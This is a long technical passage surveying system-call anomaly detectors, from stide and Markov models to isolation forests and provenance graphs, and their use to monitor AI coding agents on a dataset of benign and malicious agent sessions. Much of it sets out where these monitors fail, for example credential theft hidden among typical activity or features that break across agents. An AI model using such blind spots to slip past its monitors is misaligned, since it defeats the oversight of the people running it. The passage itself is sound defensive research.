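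Suppose all 1,000 training traces contain `execve`, `openat`, `read` and `close`, 100 contain `socket` and `connect`, and 50 contain `sendto`. With rates, the new trace gets a weight of 0.125 × ln 10, or 0.29, for each of `socket` and `connect`, and 0.125 × ln 20, or 0.37, for `sendto`. The other four calls get a weight of zero because ln(1,000/1,000) = 0, so only the network calls have any weight.

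It also makes the detector ignore those four calls. A program could open 200,000 files, and the weight of `openat` would still be zero. If no training trace contains a call, df(*t*) is zero and the formula divides by zero. A common variant, ln((1 + *N*)/(1 + df(*t*))) + 1, fixes both problems and gives an unseen call a factor of 7.9 in this example, the largest possible.

On agents, TF-IDF may not single out network calls, because a coding agent routinely has to contact its model. The median benign session in ACE contains 29 `connect` calls, so at least half of all benign sessions contain one, and the inverse document frequency of `connect` across benign sessions is at most ln 2, or 0.69.

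### Arguments, paths and addresses

Everything so far uses only the names of calls. *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) observed that host-based anomaly detection on ordinary software often relied on call sequences too. But in the new trace, the program makes the same calls whether it opens `auth.ts` or `/home/user/.aws/credentials`.

The most direct fix is to treat the call and its argument as one item, so that opening `auth.ts` and opening the credentials file become different events. The vocabulary then has no limit, because users keep creating new file names.

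Grouping file paths into categories keeps the feature set small. A designer might use project files, system libraries, temporary files, credentials and everything else. A previously unseen path takes the category of its directory or, if the directory has none, goes into "everything else". The sorting rules are the weak point, since they would count a `notes.txt` that contains a password as a project file.

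Another approach describes an argument by a number, such as its length. Craciunas (2007) presented a detector for ordinary software that learns the mean *μ* and variance *σ*² of an argument's length and then uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of a longer string of length *l*:

*p*(*l*) = *σ*² / (*l* − *μ*)², for *l* > *μ*.

If paths average 40 characters with a standard deviation of 10, a path of 140 characters gets a bound of 100/10,000, or 0.01. Any string gets a score, even one that did not occur in training. The score helps detect attacks that pass abnormally long strings to a program. It doesn't help detect the theft in the example, because `/home/user/.aws/credentials` has only 27 characters.

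A detector can also count how many different files or addresses a session touches. The new trace contacts one address and the normal trace contacts none, but that difference is hard to detect in a whole agent session. The median benign session in ACE contacts 11 external addresses, and one in ten contacts 13 or more, so a theft that adds one address to a typical session stays within the normal range. These counts are better at revealing an agent that scans a network or reads an entire disk.

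### Process pairs, timing and learned vectors

A parent-child pair records which program started which, such as `npm` starting `node`. If `npm` started `curl` for the first time, the pair would be new even though both programs were familiar. These pairs work well on servers, which start few programs, but a coding agent starts shells constantly. Falco, a rule engine designed for Linux servers, has a rule against unexpected shells. When King and colleagues applied the rule to ACE, it fired in 99.3% of benign sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. A pair in which the agent starts a shell is therefore almost useless as evidence, and only pairs further down the process tree are likely to help a detector much.

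Timing features include the gap between two events and the number of events per second. In the earlier log of a credentials theft, the program connected to the network 4.4 milliseconds after reading the credentials file. A short gap is weak evidence that the two actions are related, since a script that reads its settings and then contacts a server can be just as quick. Gaps also depend on the load on the machine, the speed of the model and the sensor, especially if it is strace.

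Embeddings replace each call with a short list of numbers learned from data. The simplest alternative, one-hot encoding, gives each call a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so any two calls are equally different. Word2Vec, a method from language processing, learns each call's vector from the calls that occur near it. If `sendto` and `sendmsg` appear in similar surroundings, their vectors will be similar, and a program that switches from one to the other will look less anomalous. Sworna and colleagues report that embeddings generalise better than n-grams on ordinary hosts but require more computation. FastText also learns vectors for fragments of names, such as the `dir` in `mkdir`, `rmdir` and `readdir`. Unlike Word2Vec, it can therefore construct a vector for a name that never occurred in training.

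The features differ in what they need to know beforehand and in how they handle something new.

| Feature | Fixed vocabulary | Treatment of an unseen value |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | List of calls | Ignored unless the list includes it |
| Short sequences | List of calls or of known sequences | New sequence, or ignored if the vector holds only known ones |
| TF-IDF | Same as the counts it weights | No defined weight without the variant formula |
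| Exact paths and addresses | None that stays complete | New every time |
| Path categories | List of categories | Category of its directory, or "other" |
| Lengths, distinct counts and times | None | Scored like any other number |
| Parent-child pairs | List of program names | New pair, even if both programs are familiar |
| Word2Vec vectors | Names from training | No vector |
| FastText vectors | Name fragments from training | Vector assembled from fragments |

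### ACE's 57 features

King and colleagues reduce each agent session's system calls to 57 numbers, in four groups.

| Group | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Session totals | 3 | All events, the logarithm of that total, and the number of distinct calls |
| Individual calls | 42 | Count, logarithm of the count, and share of all events, for each of 14 calls |
| Combinations | 8 | For example, writes divided by reads, or the smaller of the counts of writes and deletions |
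| Addresses and paths | 4 | Distinct addresses, distinct external addresses, distinct paths, and distinct paths that begin with `/tmp` |

The logarithms compress extreme values. At the 99th percentile, a benign session starts 63 programs and a malicious one 23,453, but after applying ln(1 + count) the values are 4.2 and 10.1. None of the features uses time, although the log has timestamps to the microsecond. Three of the combinations add little or no new information, because each is a call's share of all events, which the second group already covers or nearly covers.

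ACE's sensor does not record `close` or `socket`, so it would reduce the normal trace to six events and the new trace to five. The ratio of writes to reads, which King and colleagues include as a sign of data theft, is 0.5 for the normal trace and 0 for the new one. The ratio falls when it should rise because the data leaves through `sendto` instead of `write`. However, the counts of `connect`, `sendto` and external addresses rise from zero to one.

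No feature contains a file name or an address. King and colleagues explain that an attacker could otherwise evade the detector by renaming things. Excluding names also helps because they built ACE with attacks that use invented credentials and addresses from ranges reserved for documentation, which a detector might otherwise learn to recognise instead of the behaviour. The drawback is that the 57 numbers would be the same whether the program in the new trace read `auth.ts` or the credentials file.

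### The feature that failed on a second agent

Features that leave out names can still depend on the agent's software. All of ACE's sessions come from Claude Code. King and colleagues also recorded 592 sessions with a different model, Devstral 2, running in a small Python program they wrote. They used these sessions to test detectors trained on ACE.

One supervised detector was TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, which used the 57 system-call features and 29 features from the transcript and tool descriptions. Its AUROC averaged 0.662 across five attack families. It ranked every attack in one family above every benign session, but scored 0.418 on credential theft, which is worse than chance. On ACE itself, it had averaged 0.874 on attack families absent from its training data. The two averages are only loosely comparable because the detector's training data also differed between the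 tests.

King and colleagues took the attack family with the worst result, shuffled the values of one feature at a time, and measured the effect on the detector. They traced the failure to the count of distinct paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code keeps caches and other working files there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The Python program holds tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. XGBoost, a detector made of decision trees, averaged 0.842 on the same sessions. King and colleagues explain that its trees can leave out a single misleading feature, while TabPFN weighs all features jointly.

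They did not test an unsupervised detector on the second agent. The effect would probably depend on how the detector scores sessions. The median benign ACE session touches one path under `/tmp`, so a change from one to zero might barely affect a detector that measures distance. A detector that flags any value outside its training range would flag 57% of the new agent's sessions for this reason alone.

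### Detail and false alarms

More detailed features can separate a theft from a routine read, but they also make routine work look new. The median benign session in ACE opens files 633 times. Suppose each opening independently has a 1% chance of involving a path that never occurred in training. A session of that length would then contain about six new events on average, and an alarm on every new path would flag about 99.8% of such sessions (1 − 0.99⁶³³).

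Names still carry information. King and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 on labelled summaries of ACE sessions that included the addresses contacted and the paths under `/tmp`. Its AUROC was 0.922 on attack families absent from training. When they retrained it with most names masked, the AUROC fell to 0.759. Some of the drop may come from ACE's artificial names. Reserved addresses can't explain much of it, since only 2.7% of malicious sessions contacted one, but file names that the attacks' creators chose might explain more.

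Including every detail can also make detection worse. King and colleagues gave three language models the same system calls in four forms, with a description of possible attacks but no labelled examples. A short summary of counts, addresses and `/tmp` paths gave an average AUROC of 0.669. The full log in order, with every argument, gave 0.583, although one of the three models did best with a log that merged repeated events. The language models may have struggled with the length of the full log, so the result is weaker evidence about detectors that use numerical features.

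A designer might instead keep exact names only for a short list of sensitive files. Even this needs care with agents. Falco's rule against reading sensitive files fired in every ACE session, benign or malicious, because Claude Code opens `/etc/passwd` while loading its libraries.

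## Modelling the order of system calls

A sequence detector checks whether each system call in a trace fits the calls before it, whereas a feature vector summarises the whole trace at once. Researchers at the University of New Mexico developed the simplest version of the detector in the 1990s and tested it on UNIX programs such as mail and print software. Later researchers tested Markov and neural versions on ordinary software too, so none of these results directly show how well sequence detectors work on agents.

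### Storing normal sequences

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, build the baseline as a list:

1. Choose a window length *k*.
2. Slide a window of *k* calls along each normal trace, one call at a time, and store every distinct sequence.
3. Slide the same window along a new trace and look up each sequence in the store.
4. Count each sequence that is not in the store as a mismatch.

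With *k* = 3, the normal trace from the earlier example gives six distinct sequences. The table compares them with the sequences in the new trace, in which a program reads a file and then sends data over the network.

| Window in the new trace | In the store? | Fewest differing positions | Mismatches in the last three windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `execve, openat, read` | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| `openat, read, close` | Yes | 0 | 0 |
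| `read, close, socket` | No | 1 | 1 |
| `close, socket, connect` | No | 2 | 2 |
| `socket, connect, sendto` | No | 3 | 3 |
| `connect, sendto, close` | No | 2 | 3 |

Four of the six windows are mismatches. The third column separates a window with one call out of place from a window that has nothing in common with the baseline. For a window *i*, it gives

*d*min(*i*) = min *d*(*i*, *j*) over all stored sequences *j*,

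where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of positions in which the two sequences differ. Hofmeyr and colleagues take the largest value in a trace and divide it by *k*, so the new trace scores 3/3, or 1, the highest possible score. They say that they cannot justify this measure theoretically and rely on experiments to show that it works.

The last column is a small version of the locality count. A server process may run for months, so its total number of mismatches will eventually pass any fixed limit. Attacks in the New Mexico data, however, produced mismatches in bursts. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter therefore counted the mismatches among the most recent 20 windows and raised an alarm when this locality count reached a threshold. A single misplaced call can cause a burst because it falls inside *k* overlapping windows, so with *k* = 6 it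 can cause six mismatches in a row.

The result for the new trace depends on which other programs are in the baseline. Suppose the normal runs also include a program that contacts a server without reading a file: `execve, socket, connect, sendto, close`. The store gains three sequences, and only two of the new trace's windows remain unseen. If the normal runs also include a script that reads its settings and then contacts a server, that script may make exactly the same calls as the new trace, leaving no mismatches. Both kinds of program are common in an agent's work.

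The result also depends on which system calls the sensor records. ACE's sensor omits `close` and `socket`, so it would reduce the new trace to `execve, openat, read, connect, sendto`. Two of the three remaining windows would be unseen, and one of them, `read, connect, sendto`, contains both the read and the transmission.

### Experiments on mail and print programs

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, first used a looser form of the method that stores pairs of calls and the distance between them. It would record from the normal trace that `read` can come one place after `openat` and `close` two places after it. With pairs up to two places apart, 8 of the new trace's 13 pairs do not occur in the normal trace. Storing pairs takes little space, but the method treats a sequence that never occurred as normal if each of its pairs did occur.

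They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a mail server with many functions and several known weaknesses. To build the baseline, they sent 112 artificial messages that varied in length, content, destination and other respects. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs for a window of six calls. Almost all these pairs appeared within the first 3,000 calls. They then traced attacks on sendmail and on lpr, a print program with its own baseline.

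| Event | Program | Unseen pairs, window of six |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that appends a message to a protected file | sendmail | 4.1% |
| Buffer overflow through the system logger, four runs | sendmail | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through the "decode" mail alias | sendmail | 0.3% |
| Attack that replaces a file through the print queue | lpr | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks | sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail forwarding loop, not an attack | sendmail | 1.8% |

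All the attacks produced mismatches, but the harmless forwarding loop produced more mismatches than several of the attacks. Entirely different programs, such as a web server and a file lister, had 4.8% to 32.1% unseen pairs against sendmail's baseline, so an attacked sendmail still behaved more like sendmail than other programs did. The experiment could not measure false alarms in real use because Forrest and colleagues had designed the baseline to cover every normal variation they thought of.

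Hofmeyr and colleagues replaced the pairs with whole sequences of 10 calls and added a file-transfer server. Sendmail's baseline contained 1,318 sequences and took up about 9 kilobytes. Most of the five successful attacks scored between 0.5 and 0.7 on the distance measure, meaning that at least one window differed from every stored sequence in at least half of its calls. The decode attack was again the hardest to detect, with a score as low as 0.2 and as few as seven mismatches.

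To measure false alarms, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded lpr in ordinary use at two universities. The recordings from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covered 77 machines and 2,766 print jobs over two weeks. The data had no labels, but the one known attack on lpr needs about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and they could check that nobody had printed that many. With a baseline of 700 jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day at MIT. Doubling the baseline to 1,400 jobs halved the rate. These rates are somewhat optimistic, because they set the threshold at the level needed to catch the one attack they had.

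Several false alarms had sensible explanations. In one case lpr had run out of disk space, and in another the file it needed to reach the printer service did not exist. An administrator would probably want to know about both.

The two universities ran the same version of lpr on the same operating system, but their baselines had only 141 sequences of length 6 in common, which was 40% of the University of New Mexico's baseline and 29% of MIT's. Both baselines still detected the attack. If two sites can differ this much in how they print, a baseline from one organisation's agents is unlikely to fit another organisation's agents well.

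Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor programs with administrator rights partly because these programs do a limited job and change little over time, whereas human users do many different things and change their habits. An agent with a shell is more like a user than a print program in this respect. The researchers also expected their method to miss an intruder who uses someone else's password, since the programs involved would behave normally. An agent that misuses a credential it found would be hard to detect for much the same reason.

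### Stored sequences, rules and hidden states

A more sophisticated model might do better than simply storing sequences. Warrender and colleagues compared four methods on the same data, with a separate baseline for each program. One was the stored-sequence method, which they named stide, short for sequence time-delay embedding.

| Method | Model of normal behaviour | What counts as a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
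| stide | All distinct sequences | A sequence that is not in the store |
| t-stide | The same sequences, with their frequencies | An unseen sequence, or one that makes up less than 0.001% of the training data |
| RIPPER | Rules that predict the last call of a sequence from the earlier ones | A sequence that breaks a high-confidence rule |
| Hidden Markov model | Hidden states, each with probabilities for the next state and the next call | A call that requires an improbable change of state or an improbable output |

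The programs included sendmail, lpr, a login program, a screen locker and an internet name server. Most of the larger data sets came from live use. Because it isn't obvious how much normal data is enough, Warrender and colleagues stopped adding traces to a program's baseline once fewer than one new sequence appeared per ten traces. The same rule could help decide how many agent sessions to record, though the rate of new sequences may never fall that low for an agent whose tasks keep changing.

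At suitable thresholds, stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each detected an average of 96.9% of attacks, missing only two traces of a tampered login program. RIPPER detected 95.3%. The hidden Markov model had the best average accuracy but took about two months to train on the largest data set, while the other methods took a few hours. T-stide consistently had more false alarms than the rest. None of the other three was clearly best, and false-alarm rates varied more between programs than between methods.

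T-stide's poor result shows that rarity can be a misleading sign of an attack. The screen locker's repetitions of the same five calls made up so much of the data that many other normal sequences looked rare. An agent's logs may have the same problem, because a single build or package installation can produce thousands of nearly identical file operations.

The detection rates are also less impressive than they look, because most programs had only one attack and an alarm at any point during it counted as success. One attack consisted of 1,001 print jobs, and a single alarm in any of them was enough. For normal data, Warrender and colleagues counted every window separately and concluded that a practical false-alarm rate should be well below 0.001 per window. At a rate of 0.001, an agent session of 3,500 events, about the average in ACE, would produce three or four false alarms.

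### What a short window cannot detect

Tan and Maxion explained the window length of six using minimal foreign sequences, which never occur in the normal data although all their shorter parts do. The earlier example `write, close, openat` is one of length 3. If the window is shorter than the sequence, the sequence produces no mismatches, so no threshold on the locality count can detect it.

They repeated the New Mexico experiments and found that one trace of the decode attack contained no minimal foreign sequence shorter than six calls, and only one of that length, `fork, connect, close, close, connect, open`. Every other attack trace they list contained a minimal foreign sequence of length two. Without that one decode trace in the collection, windows of length two would have detected every attack.

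Tan and Maxion then tested the explanation on artificial data with an alphabet of eight symbols. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of lengths 2 to 9 into a regular stream of a million symbols and tried windows of lengths 2 to 15. Stide detected an inserted sequence only when its window was at least as long as the sequence. A Markov detector, which uses the probability of the next symbol, detected every inserted sequence at every window length. However, the test favoured the Markov detector because Tan and Maxion had built the inserted sequences from rare parts. An unseen sequence made of common parts would be harder for the Markov detector to detect.

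A designer cannot determine the right window length from the normal data, because minimal foreign sequences occur only in new traces. A longer window needs more training data to cover normal behaviour. In the lpr recordings, shorter sequences reached a stable baseline much sooner, and Warrender and colleagues found slightly better average results for stide with length 6 than with length 10. Tan and Maxion state that an overly long window increases computing time but does not reduce detection accuracy, which is true of finding foreign sequences but does not account for the extra training data.

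A mismatch in an attack trace may be unrelated to the attack. Tan and Maxion point out that nobody had traced the unseen sequences back to the attackers' actions. The six-call sequence in the decode trace could be normal behaviour that was missing from the baseline. Attackers can also shape their activity to resemble normal sequences, so a trace without mismatches is not necessarily harmless.

### Markov chains and hidden Markov models

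A stored-sequence detector treats a common sequence and one that occurred once in a million calls alike. A Markov chain keeps the difference by estimating how likely each call is after the one before it:

*P*(*b* | *a*) = *n*(*a*, *b*) / *n*(*a*),

where *n*(*a*, *b*) is the number of times call *b* directly follows call *a* in the normal data, and *n*(*a*) is the number of times any call follows *a*. In the normal trace, `read` always follows `openat`, so its probability is 1. After `close`, the next call is `openat` once and `write` once, so each has a probability of 0.5.

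The new trace causes a difficulty because `socket` never follows `close` in the normal trace. Its probability is zero, and so is the probability of the whole trace. A common remedy is to add 1 to every count. With the eight distinct calls in the two traces, the formula becomes

*P*(*b* | *a*) = (*n*(*a*, *b*) + 1) / (*n*(*a*) + 8).

The probability of `read` after `openat` falls to 3/10, and that of `socket` after `close` rises to 1/10. The baseline doesn't contain `socket`, so every call after it gets a probability of 1/8. The average of −ln *P* over pairs of consecutive calls is 1.38 for the normal trace and 1.78 for the new one. The gap is small because the baseline has only nine calls, so the added counts have a large effect.

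A chain that conditions on more than one previous call can represent longer patterns, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Sendmail's baseline used 53 different calls, so there are 53⁵, or about 418 million, possible sequences of five calls. Nearly all of them would be missing from the training data.

A hidden Markov model has a set of states that the sensor does not observe directly. Each state might correspond roughly to a stage of the program, such as reading input or sending a reply. If *z* is a sequence of states, the probability of a trace *x* is

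*P*(*x*) = Σ over all *z* of ∏ *P*(*z*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ₋₁) *P*(*x*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ).

With *S* states and *S* possible calls, the model needs about 2*S*² probabilities, or 3,200 for the 40 states that Warrender and colleagues used for most programs. They followed the possible states through each trace and flagged any call that the model could produce only through an improbable step. They used this method instead of the formula above because the formula's score depends on the trace's length.

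A hidden Markov model can generalise better than a list of sequences. If a program's normal runs make the same call one, three or four times in a row, the model will probably accept two in a row, whereas stide would report some mismatches. In the New Mexico data such variations were always harmless. However, if one state is used for several parts of a program, the model may join the beginning of one normal pattern to the end of another, and so accept a sequence that never happened.

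### Neural prediction of the next call

A neural network can condition on the whole history without storing a separate probability for every possible sequence. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method*, treated system calls as words and trained a network to predict the next one. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that carries an internal memory from each call to the next. The network converts each call into a list of numbers, updates its memory, and gives a probability to every call that could come next. For a trace of *l* calls,

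*P*(*x*) = ∏ *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *l*,

and the anomaly score is the average negative log-likelihood,

*A*(*x*) = −(1/*l*) Σ ln *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Dividing by *l* prevents long traces from scoring high just because they are long, but it also means that a short attack barely raises the score of a long trace. Suppose a trace has 10,000 calls and the network assigns each a probability of 0.9. The score is then 0.105. If ten of those calls instead have a probability of 0.0001, the score rises only to 0.114. A window of 100 calls that contains all ten would score 1.02.

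Kim and colleagues evaluated their model mainly on ADFA-LD, a public collection of system call traces that Creech and Hu recorded around 2012 on Ubuntu 11.04. They trained the model on 833 normal traces and no attacks, so it was unsupervised in the benign-only sense. They tested it on 4,372 other normal traces and 746 attack traces of six types.

They trained three networks of different sizes and combined their scores:

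*f*(*x*) = (1/3) Σ *σ*(*fᵢ*(*x*) − *bᵢ*), with *σ*(*u*) = max(*u*, 0.001*u*).

Here *fᵢ* is the score from network *i*, and *bᵢ* is that network's median score on the normal training traces. The function *σ* shrinks scores below the median almost to zero, so a very low score from one network cannot cancel out a high score from another. The combination had an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.890 for a plain average and 0.859 for voting.

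The detector had a false positive rate of 16% at 90% recall. Kim and colleagues compared this rate with figures from Creech and Hu (2014) instead of running the other detectors themselves.

| Detector on ADFA-LD | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine, a neural network with hand-made features | 13% |
| LSTM (Kim and colleagues) | 16% |
| Stored sequences (stide) | 23% |
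| Hidden Markov model | 42% |

The LSTM improved on stide, but its false-alarm rate of 16% is still far too high for practical use. That is about 700 false alarms among the normal test traces, slightly more than the number of attacks detected. If 0.5% of traces were attacks, precision would be under 3%. The hidden Markov model had the best average accuracy in the 1999 comparison but came last on ADFA-LD, so rankings from one collection evidently do not carry over reliably to another.

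Older data gave much better results. On traces from a 1998 Solaris server, one LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.994 and detected every attack at a false positive rate of 2.3%, but there were only 41 attacks. Kim and colleagues then applied the same network, without retraining, to the New Mexico lpr traces and obtained an AUROC of 0.969. They conclude that such models transfer well between systems, but the test was fairly easy because the two operating systems were closely related and all 2,002 attack traces came from one type of attack. They did not try to transfer the network to ADFA-LD because its operating system was too different.

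These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have continued to apply language models to system calls, as in *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023), and newer collections contain more information than ADFA-LD, which lists only the calls. For example, the Leipzig Intrusion Detection Data Set (LID-DS), first published in 2019, also records arguments, return values, times and thread numbers, though like ADFA-LD it contains no agent sessions. A detector can use the thread numbers to model each thread separately, which avoids false alarms from interleaved calls.

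### pH and ebpH

Anil Somayaji, who worked on the 1996 experiments, implemented the method as pH, short for process homeostasis, a modification to version 2.2 of the Linux kernel. Like the original method, pH stored pairs of calls. It responded to anomalies by delaying system calls.

Findlay (2020), in *Host-Based Anomaly Detection with Extended BPF*, rebuilt pH with eBPF to avoid changing the kernel itself, where a mistake can crash the machine. The new system, ebpH, monitors system calls across the whole machine and learns a separate profile for each executable file. When a process departs from its profile, ebpH warns the user but does not slow the process down. Findlay reports negligible overhead and no kernel crashes during development and early testing. The benchmarks, which included compiling the Linux kernel and recording ordinary activity for three and seven days, measured speed.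 Findlay left a security analysis of ebpH to future work.

A separate profile for each executable would suit some of an agent's work. `git`, for example, has a fairly limited range of behaviour, whether a person or an agent starts it. Profiles of Python, Node.js or a shell would be much broader, because these programs run whatever script they receive, and a coding agent does much of its work through them.

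## Scoring feature vectors and event graphs

Two runs of the same program can make their calls in different orders, which may cause a sequence detector to raise a false alarm. A detector can avoid this by scoring a feature vector, such as ACE's 57 numbers per session, or a provenance graph, which connects events through the processes and files they share. Most measured results for these detectors come from servers, cloud hosts and desktop machines, not from agents.

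A small invented baseline helps to compare the vector methods. It contains 256 benign agent sessions, each described by two numbers: files opened and reads made, both in hundreds. The two numbers rise together, and the sessions spread evenly from (1, 1) to (6, 6). Three malicious sessions then arrive:

- **(4, 4):** the agent steals one credentials file in the middle of ordinary work.
- **(6, 1):** the agent opens 600 files but reads little, as if checking which ones it can access.
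- **(12, 12):** the agent reads through a large part of the disk.

### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It works because random cuts through a data set usually separate an unusual point from the rest sooner than an ordinary one.

1. Draw a random sample of sessions, typically 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, pick a random value between the sample's lowest and highest values for it, and split the sample there.
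3. Split each part again in the same way until every session is alone or the tree is eight splits deep.
4. Build many such trees, each from a new sample.

To score a session, the detector passes it down every tree and counts the splits on its path. If the path ends in a group of *m* sessions that the tree never finished separating, the detector adds *c*(*m*), the average number of further splits they would need. The score is

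*s* = 2^(−E[*h*]/*c*(*n*)), with *c*(*n*) = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*,

where E[*h*] is the mean path length over all trees, *n* is the sample size and *H*(*i*) is approximately ln *i* + 0.577. For *n* = 256, *c* is about 10.24. A session with a mean path of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.24), or about 0.71, and one with a mean path of 10.24 scores exactly 0.5.

The method accepts either unlabelled or benign-only training data, but the choice changes how it handles extreme values. In ACE, the 99th percentile for programs started per session is 63 for benign sessions and 23,453 for malicious ones. Suppose an unlabelled sample holds 255 sessions that start between 1 and 63 programs and one that starts 23,453. A random split on that count has a 99.7% chance of falling between 63 and 23,453, which isolates the extreme session at once. If the feature is the logarithm of the count, the chance drops to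 about 59%. With benign-only data, no split can fall above 63, because 63 is the highest value in the sample. A session that starts 23,453 programs then follows the same path as one that starts 63.

In unlabelled data, similar attacks make one another harder to isolate. Small samples reduce this problem. If 0.5% of sessions are attacks, a sample of 256 sessions contains only about 1.3 attacks on average.

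With the invented benign-only baseline, (12, 12) takes the same path as (6, 6) in every tree. The path for (6, 1) is about as long, since each split on either feature leaves it at one end of the remaining sample. All three sessions score roughly 0.65, so any threshold that flags (12, 12) and (6, 1) also flags the benign session at (6, 6). The theft at (4, 4) ends up deep in the trees among ordinary sessions and scores just under 0.5. No threshold can separate it from them, because all its values are typical. Many real attacks on agents may also have typical values, given that the median malicious session in ACE matches the median benign one even on the most informative features.

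Having many features makes a narrow attack harder to isolate. If an attack changes only one of ACE's 57 features, a path of eight splits has about a 13% chance of using that feature (1 − (56/57)⁸).

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. Trained on benign or mostly benign data, it should rebuild normal sessions well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², where *x* is the original vector and *x̂* is the rebuilt one.

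In the invented baseline, the two features are equal, so one number can describe a session. A simple autoencoder could store their average, *m*, and rebuild the session as (*m*, *m*). For (4, 4), the error is zero. For (6, 1), the average is 3.5 and the error is 2.5² + 2.5², or 12.5. The autoencoder therefore detects a combination that never occurred in the baseline, even though each value is within its normal range. However, it rebuilds (12, 12) perfectly, because the values are larger than usual but still equal.

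If the network can store two numbers instead of one, it can copy any input exactly, so its error is zero for every session, including all three attacks. Real autoencoders compress dozens of features, but they have a milder form of the same weakness. A network flexible enough to rebuild rare benign sessions may also rebuild attacks, especially attacks made up of familiar actions. A designer cannot tell from benign data alone when this starts, because the error on benign sessions usually keeps falling as the network grows. Checking for it requires some examples of attacks, which partly defeats the purpose of an unsupervised detector.

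### One-class boundaries

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data and scores a session by which side it falls on and how far away it is. Training solves

minimise ½‖*w*‖² − *ρ* + (1/(*νn*)) Σ *ξᵢ*,

subject to *w*·*φ*(*xᵢ*) ≥ *ρ* − *ξᵢ* and *ξᵢ* ≥ 0 for every training session *i*.

The function *φ* maps sessions into a space where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one around the original data. The vector *w* and the offset *ρ* define the boundary, and *ξᵢ* measures how far training session *i* falls outside it. The designer chooses *ν*, the upper limit on the share of training sessions that fall outside. With 10,000 sessions and *ν* = 0.01, at most 100 can fall outside. The anomaly score of a new session *x* is *ρ* − *w*·*φ*(*x*), which is positive outside the boundary.

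If the training data is unlabelled, choosing *ν* also means guessing what fraction of it is attacks. If the value is too low, the boundary has to include some attacks, and if it is too high, the boundary excludes unusual but harmless work.

The designer also has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which gives two sessions a similarity of exp(−*γd*²), where *d* is the distance between them. The session at (6, 1) is about 3.5 units from the nearest baseline session. With *γ* = 0.01, their similarity is 0.88, so the boundary is loose and may include the attack. With *γ* = 10, even a benign session one unit from its nearest neighbour has a similarity of about 0.00005 to it, so the boundary wraps tightly around each training session and excludes almost everything new. As with the autoencoder, benign data gives limited guidance on choosing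 *γ* between these extremes.

| Malicious session | Isolation forest | Autoencoder storing one number | One-class SVM with a moderate *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | Just under 0.5 | 0 | Inside |
| (6, 1) | About 0.65, like benign (6, 6) | 12.5 | Outside |
| (12, 12) | About 0.65, like benign (6, 6) | 0 | Outside |

The SVM does best here partly because the example has only two features and an evenly filled baseline. None of the methods can detect the theft at (4, 4), because neither number shows which file the agent read.

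### From events to a graph

A provenance graph keeps the relationships that a vector of totals discards. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the events between them, each with a type and a time. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) presents a framework for building detectors that use these graphs and describes the pipeline that most such detectors now share. The detector turns names and paths into numbers, divides the graph into manageable pieces, trains a neural network on benign activity and uses the network's prediction errors as anomaly scores.

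Two small graphs are enough to show how this works. An arrow points in the direction in which data or control flows.

| Event | Normal graph | New graph |
|---|---|---|
| Start | shell → `node` | shell → `python3` |
| Read | `auth.ts` → `node` | `.aws/credentials` → `python3` |
| Output | `node` → `report.txt` (write) | `python3` → 203.0.113.42 (send) |

In the new graph, a path leads from the credentials file through `python3` to an outside address. The path would be the same if the program waited an hour before sending, but a window of consecutive events would then probably not include both the read and the send. Busy processes, however, create misleading paths. If `python3` had read 500 files, the graph would connect all 500 to the address, even if the program sent the contents of only one.

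### Unicorn and Kairos

Unicorn, published in 2020, compares whole graphs. It first labels every node by type, then repeatedly extends each label with the incoming events and the labels of the nodes they came from. After two rounds, the address in the new graph has a label meaning roughly "received data from a process that a process started and that read a file". Unicorn counts the labels in a histogram, gives older events less weight and compresses the result into a short, fixed-length sketch. It clusters the sketches from benign runs and raises an alarm when a later sketch fits no cluster or the system moves between clusters in an unfamiliar way.

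A simplified comparison of the two small graphs ignores the compression and the weighting by age. Each graph has four nodes, and each node gets one label at the start and one in each of two rounds, for a total of 12 labels per graph. The labels for the shell, the working process and the input file match across the two graphs at every stage, but those for the output node never do. The graphs therefore share 9 of 15 distinct labels, a similarity of 0.6.

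The similarity is low because the graphs are tiny. If each also contained the same 1,000 other nodes, the similarity would be 3,009/3,015, or 0.998, so a short attack can barely lower the similarity of a large graph. With labels that record only types, a test runner that reads its settings and reports to a server would match the theft exactly. An alarm also gives an analyst little to work with because, as Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, one score for a whole graph does not identify any suspicious event.

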